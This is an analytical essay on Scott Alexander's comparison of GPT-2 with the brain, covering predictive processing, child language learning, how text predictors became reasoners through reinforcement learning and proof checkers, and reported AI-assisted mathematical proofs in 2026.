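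None of this rules out prediction in the brain. Many experiments have found a stronger brain response about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, which could reflect prediction but could also reflect the extra work of fitting the word into the sentence. In *Language Models*, a 2026 commentary on the work by Schönmann and colleagues, Antonello points out that such studies find only correlations and that researchers need experiments that intervene on the causes.

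Alexander's comparison also concerns learning, and even a brain that predicts words may have learned language in some other way. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth examined why the internal activity of language models matches brain activity. The parts of a model that were best at predicting the next word matched the brain less well than other parts did. They proposed that the models match because they have picked up many general features of language that any good learner would need. If so, GPT-2 and the brain have learned similar things, but the match is little evidence of how they learned them.

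Reading times also suggest that people aren't simply better versions of GPT-2. People slow down at words they don't expect, and Oh and Linzen (2026) report that probabilities from large language models account for reading times better than simple counts of word sequences do. But the larger versions of GPT-2, which predict text better than the smaller ones, predict human reading times worse, so improving the model made it less like people in this respect. The likely reason is that larger models have learned so many names and rare phrases that they can predict words a person wouldn't expect.

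### What a child has instead of the web

Children learn to talk from far less language than GPT-2 was trained on. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, put the difference at several orders of magnitude and call children's ability to learn from so little the central mystery of the subject. At a generous estimate of 10 million words a year, a child has heard 100 million by the age of ten. GPT-2's training data was 77 times as large, and the largest recent models were trained on more than 100,000 times as much.

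The comparison leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does. A commenter called jp wrote under Alexander's first post that a person who wants to know how many legs a dog has can picture one and count, but GPT-2 had never seen a dog. Another reader at the time asked GPT-2, which wrote that a dog has as many legs as a man but fewer than a gorilla. Later models get this right, so the fact was available in text. Many models now also train on pictures, which reduces the difference jp described but not the difference in quantity.

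Alexander answered the objection about contact with the world with a parable about water on Slate Star Codex. In it, children argue over the AI, and then two angels say that humans only shuffle thoughts derived from sense data and have no connection with reality either. The parable is a good reply to anyone who thinks words can never carry meaning without perfect contact with things, but a weaker one to jp's practical worry about which information a learner receives. Connell and Lynott (2024), in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?*, set a stricter standard, by which a model can inform us about human thought only if it learns, processes and represents information in a way that people plausibly could. A learner that needs thousands of lifetimes of reading doesn't meet that standard, however well it writes.

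### People who are not concentrating

Sarah Constantin made a narrower comparison in 2019, concluding that GPT-2 could pass for a person on autopilot. OpenAI's samples seemed normal when she skimmed them and absurd when she read them with care. In the battle with the orcs, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In the Kennedy speech, scientists rebuild the president's brain with a sample from his chest. A few of her acquaintances could find nothing wrong in the samples even when asked to look. She also cited the economist Robin Hanson, who had found that most of his students learn which words go together but miss the structure behind them.

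Alexander wanted to play down humans in general, but Constantin did so only for people who aren't paying attention. She thought effortful attention and explicit reasoning were different, and that machine learning mostly could not do them yet. Her view fits GPT-2 better because it explains why the same text could impress a reader who skimmed it and disappoint that reader on a careful reading.

However, it rests on her own reading and that of a few friends, and one of her readers proposed a different explanation. People overlook a repeated "the" because the mind corrects it automatically, and they may correct nonsense in the same way, by rounding it to the nearest thing that makes sense. If so, skimming readers supply the world model that the text lacks, and GPT-2's ability to fool them is no evidence that they think as it does.

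In an essay about a year after GPT-2's release, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist defended it on different grounds. Linguists and psychologists had argued for decades about what a machine would need in order to use language. In 2001 Marcus surveyed 21 neural networks built to learn only the English past tense and asked which design features the successful ones shared. GPT-2 wrote long, grammatical sentences in many styles, and nostalgebraist was annoyed that Marcus dismissed it instead of asking what its success implied.

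GPT-2's results were equivocal on the "wug test", in which a child sees one "wug", then another, and has to say "wugs". nostalgebraist found GPT-2 more interesting for this, because it showed that a system could do harder things before it mastered easier ones. RAVEN later gave better evidence of this ability, finding that GPT-2 chose the right ending for 72 of the 74 new plurals it made. The same study found nonsense words like "wug" in GPT-2's training data, so a test with such words is less reliable for a model than for a child.

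About a year later, nostalgebraist stood by the main point, that GPT-2 displayed skills which only people had shown before and so could refute some theories about what those skills require. But nostalgebraist no longer thought that GPT-2's design was specially suited to language. OpenAI had since found that the same design also worked well for images, video and mathematics, and its results made it more plausible that older designs would have caught up given enough data and computing power. This removes much of the reason to look for GPT-2's design in the brain. The remaining evidence, about how much a general learner can get from text, supports Alexander's view of language but does not affect his comparison with the brain.

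### Alexander's 2026 version

In February 2026 Alexander restated his position in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* on Astral Codex Ten, responding to readers of the journalist Kelsey Piper. Piper had explained in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* that a model trained only to predict text treats an instruction as more text to continue, and that developers then train it to follow instructions. Her readers objected that this training only adds layers to a next-token predictor.

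Alexander replied that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses how it was trained with how it thinks. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Evolution also gave people a way to learn, which Alexander takes to be mainly predicting the next piece of sense data, and people developed the habits they use in arithmetic through that learning. Similarly, companies design AIs to make money, the AIs learn mostly by predicting the next token, and the resulting network does arithmetic by whatever method the training produced. In his view, "next-token predictor" describes an AI at the same level as "next-sense-datum predictor" describes a person, and neither label describes the actual thinking.

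His example is a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line ends in fixed-width text. Claude has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the width. By Alexander's account, which he calls half-hearted, a separate internal feature for each of 100 positions would use a lot of the model's resources, and a single feature that grew along the line would be too imprecise. Claude instead places the count on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and it compares two such curves by rotating them. Even when the task is literally to predict a token, the network's calculation has little to do with which tokens usually follow which.

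This is a better argument than the one from 2019, when Alexander wrote that GPT-2 "works the same way" as the dreaming brain and did not distinguish how a system learns from what it does afterwards. Now he compares the training, calls the likeness very close but not exact, and expects differences in the results. He also has evidence from inside a model, which he lacked before. The new position is more modest. As one reader pointed out to another in the comments, it establishes only that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" cannot show that AIs think differently from people, and leaves open whether they do.

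The evidence about people is still the weaker half of the comparison. Alexander admits he is oversimplifying when he suggests that children learn addition partly because only addition lets them predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025) argue in *Predictive coding* that prediction in the brain is a more cognitive process than the theory described. If it works mainly on abstract patterns, "next sense-datum" is a poor name for what the brain predicts.

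The best objection from Alexander's readers concerns motive. One reader agreed that people and AIs both predict in some limited sense, but said that prediction doesn't explain why a person says one thing and not another, and that people also judge their words before they speak. Someone who orders soup says what will get them soup, even if most customers would say something else. A model in training also can't influence the text it reads, whereas a child who cries or reaches for a cup changes what happens next. Some supporters of predictive processing answer that action is a way of making predictions come true, but Alexander doesn't argue this in the post. Developers have since given models something closer to aims by rewarding them for successful answers. To that extent, models have become more like people for a reason that his argument from prediction doesn't cover.

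## Could a text predictor learn to reason and prove theorems?

Programs that began as text predictors can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Alexander was right in 2019 that such programs could learn to reason, though text prediction alone was not enough. Nobody has yet proved the statement he used as his example.

### Counting, acronyms and verse

Alexander based his argument that AIs could learn to reason on the smaller abilities he saw in GPT-2: counting to five, matching words to acronyms and writing poetry.

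Alexander's examples were shaky. "One, two, three, four, five" is a very common sequence, so a program can complete it without being able to count. Most of the acronyms GPT-2 invented did not match the words they stood for. Even the poetry lacked rhyme and metre until Gwern trained GPT-2 further, as Alexander acknowledged on Slate Star Codex.

A better test of an ability is whether it works on unfamiliar material. Someone who can count 30 letters can also count 29. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models would differ from people in this respect, because a model trained to predict text should lean towards likely text even when a task has only one right answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 eleven tasks and found this effect repeatedly. GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29; the number 30 is much more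 common in writing. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when told to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

Simple ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, gave the clearest results. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It also did better on familiar ciphers, such as a shift of 13 places, which is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, it correctly decoded a sentence about something that was not exactly planned from the beginning, but with a shift of 12, it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

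McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected failures, so the scores are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use, but better evidence of what its abilities were like. GPT-4 decoded 13% of the unlikely messages, which it could not have done by guessing what people usually write, so it must have learned something of the method. But its training in prediction still biased its answers towards familiar text.

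In 2024 McCoy's group repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text, and needed less written reasoning to reach such answers. Many current models can also write and run a short program that counts the letters, which avoids the problem.

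### A forecast that little would come of it

nostalgebraist, who had defended GPT-2 against Marcus, was much less hopeful about reasoning. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft from July 2021, nostalgebraist forecast that scaling would mostly "de-noise" abilities that small models already had. Larger models would be more reliable and very useful, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would more often produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it."

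The draft accepts much of the case for scaling, including that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities, because nobody can fully predict a textbook on advanced geometry without being able to write one. But nostalgebraist doubted that scaling would get there, because the abilities that matter might appear only with the last tiny improvements in prediction, which would be too expensive to reach. The evidence came from BERT-Large, an older language model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. With further training on each task, BERT-Large did about as well on most tasks as GPT-3 did from a handful of examples in its prompt.

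Gwern drew the opposite lesson from GPT-3, which could pick up tasks from examples, an ability nobody had predicted. nostalgebraist replied that a larger model may simply be better at guessing which task the person has in mind.

The forecast that models would make little progress in abstract reasoning was wrong, as their mathematical work in 2026 shows. The narrower forecast about size is harder to judge, because developers did more than make models larger. By the time the draft appeared in November 2021, nostalgebraist was no longer sure of everything in it.

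### What comes after "P != NP"?

Alexander's boldest claim concerned P versus NP, a famous problem about computation. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, explains it with an example from Facebook. Suppose someone has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group almost instantly. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one, and there are far too many to try.

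P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No one has proved whether the two classes are the same. Most researchers believe they are not, which they write as P ≠ NP, or "P != NP" on a keyboard.

Alexander's imaginary predictor would be trained on many proofs, and with near-infinite computing power it would become extremely good at predicting the next step in any of them. He thought the simplest model that could do this would probably have the same structure as mathematics, or as the brains of mathematicians. Given the prompt "P != NP", the predictor would predict one step after another until it had a proof, as GPT-2 had continued the story about Legolas. He added that it would still be a pattern-matcher, because at a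 high enough level pattern-matching is "what intelligence is."

But a good predictor continues a text as its likely author would. On the web, "P != NP" usually comes before a remark that the problem is open, and sometimes before an amateur's faulty proof. A perfect predictor would reproduce the remark or the faulty proof, even if it could write a correct proof. nostalgebraist made the general point in 2021 that much of a language model's task is to infer which abilities the current writer lacks and make the mistakes that writer would make.

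A more careful prompt removes part of this difficulty. It might give the opening of a correct proof in a respected journal, so that only good mathematics would be a likely continuation. Alexander's reply to the sceptics is also persuasive here, since nobody can reliably predict the steps of unfamiliar proofs without some grasp of why they follow. But the training data contains only proofs that people have found. Following someone else's proof is easier than finding one that nobody has found, so a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

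Near-infinite computing power also makes the thought experiment too easy. A program with that much power could check every possible proof in order of length. It would eventually find a proof of P ≠ NP, if there is one, without having learned anything. On real computers, a predictor is useful because it suggests promising steps, so the search doesn't have to try everything.

### Training on answers that a program can check

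Developers turned text predictors into reasoners by adding reinforcement learning. They still begin with next-token prediction on a huge amount of text. Then the model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks the results, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to correct answers more probable, whether or not somebody would have been likely to write those answers.

This training works well with long written reasoning. A model that has to answer at once must do all its work while computing a few tokens. If it can write first, it can record intermediate results, try a method, detect a contradiction and start again.

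Final answers in arithmetic are easy to check, but a proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, requires every step of a proof to follow from fixed rules, and a computer checks that it does. People still need to check that the theorem was translated correctly into Lean. Gasarch (2026) explains in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that a mistake in translation could lead Lean to verify a different theorem from the one intended.

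A checker greatly improves a program's chance of completing a long argument correctly. Suppose a program gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Without a checker, it would complete a proof of 10,000 steps without error about once in 22,000 attempts. If a checker caught each wrong step and let the program try again, the program would need only about ten extra steps on average. This calculation ignores the harder problem of choosing steps that lead towards a proof, but it shows how a checker can keep errors from compounding as they did in GPT-2's stories.

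Researchers disagreed in 2025 and 2026 about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out abilities it had already learned by predicting text. nostalgebraist had argued earlier for the second view, comparing a language model to a mouse in a maze. Food at the end of the maze gives the mouse a reason to show what it can do, but a prompt gives the model no such reason. Further training provides one, and nostalgebraist noted that adjusting a small subset of the model's parameters could be enough.

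Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University supported this view in 2025 by giving models many tries at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first try, but the original predictors solved more problems when given enough tries. This suggested that the training had mostly taught the models to choose good solutions they could already produce. Researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems that the original failed on every try.

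These results are compatible, since the Nvidia team used much more training. The distinction also depends on how many tries one allows. A language model gives almost any string of tokens some tiny probability, so in principle it could write any proof by luck. But if it would succeed only once in a trillion years of tries, it has no useful ability to write that proof. A method that makes success likely on long proofs therefore adds a real ability, even if every step was already possible.

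### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch thought at first that such successes might stay rare, because this one was a counterexample and the necessary mathematics already existed. He wrote in September, in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, that this view "did not age well." OpenAI had solved ten more problems in August. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar prizes.

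Gasarch also dropped his point about existing mathematics, because he suspected that 99% of theorems use known mathematics. Alexander had answered the charge of pattern-matching in much the same way.

Some of the proofs contain ideas that surprised specialists. One concerns how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used an arrangement of 1,581 points to prove that four are not enough. OpenAI's model proved that five are not enough either. It showed that if any colouring with five colours existed, one of a more regular type would also have to exist, and then that the regular type is impossible. Mathematicians had studied similar regular colourings, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*,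 had assumed that the model found its proof by searching for a larger arrangement of points.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks stranger still. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI released the proof on 6 October as one of 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. She found the paper horribly written and said that it invented "a completely new bizarre code". If a system that blends old material can produce this proof, blending is a poor reason to deny that the system has ideas.

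*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said in November that he had found a proof "working with Claude". The hypothesis dates from 1859. Prime numbers thin out in a regular way, and the hypothesis limits how far their count can stray from the expected number. For example, there are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error to something on the order of a million, the square root of a trillion. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

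Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Lean version of the proof is 17.4 million lines long. His title mocks "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021. He also observes that no AI result with a Lean proof has needed to be retracted, while several without one have. Even very strong models therefore benefited from checking their proofs in Lean, which Alexander's predictor could not do.

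These results bear out his claim that reason could develop in a system that starts by predicting text. They are weaker support for the idea that prediction would be enough, because he left out the rewards, the checkers, and people like Alpöge who chose the problems and worked on them with the models.

### How near is a proof of P ≠ NP?

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had proved a simpler relative of P ≠ NP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It compares two classes, VP and VNP, in which calculations use a much wider range of values than the zeros and ones of ordinary logic.

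Both proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc. The better-known determinant is ad − bc. Computers can work out determinants quickly even for large tables, because terms with opposite signs allow shortcuts. The new proofs show that no sequence of additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that for a table with n rows, Anthropic's proof requires a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

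exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)), for some positive constant c

Any fixed power of n can be written as exp(k × log n), which eventually falls behind. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, far more than the proven minimum.

The result encouraged Aaronson, who raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. The next day OpenAI settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers) must grow with their size. Aaronson had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever," that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

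Lance Fortnow, who has written a book about the problem, disagrees. He also believes that P ≠ NP, but he wrote on 3 December, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every fast algorithm fails, including every neural network, and he thinks nobody understands computation well enough to do that. He compared using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that people could once have said the same about proving the best way to stack spheres, but mathematicians eventually found a proof, even though it had to rule out every other arrangement.

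Fortnow's record gives some reason for caution. In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, he admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years. The result about the permanent also shows that AI can rule out every fast method of a certain kind. But those methods use only addition and multiplication, whereas P ≠ NP is about anything a computer can do. Nobody knows whether the new proof techniques extend that far.

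### Alexander's forecasts with dates

Alexander was much more definite in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026) than he had been in 2019. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, with 2031 the most likely year. These forecasts assume no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause in AI research.

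He argues that AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions in quantum physics. It still gets confused, makes things up, does not act well on its own and has a poor sense of its situation, but he expects these weaknesses to fade as models manage longer tasks. He is least sure about how much AI will speed up its own development.

Alexander also separates what AI can do from what employers use it for. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50% chance within ten. If the forecasts are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI is doing half of those jobs within three years is about 6%. If people are still doing most office work in 2030, that will therefore be little evidence about whether he was right. Trying AI on those jobs would be a better test, because it would show whether AI could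 do them.

He expects progress to continue past human level, and gives a 50% chance that within four years of AGI, AI will be obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. One reason he gives for slower progress is that AI has fewer examples to learn from at the top of the human range. The proofs of the following autumn weaken that argument for mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean can reward work that no person has done before, but most knowledge work has no equivalent checker.
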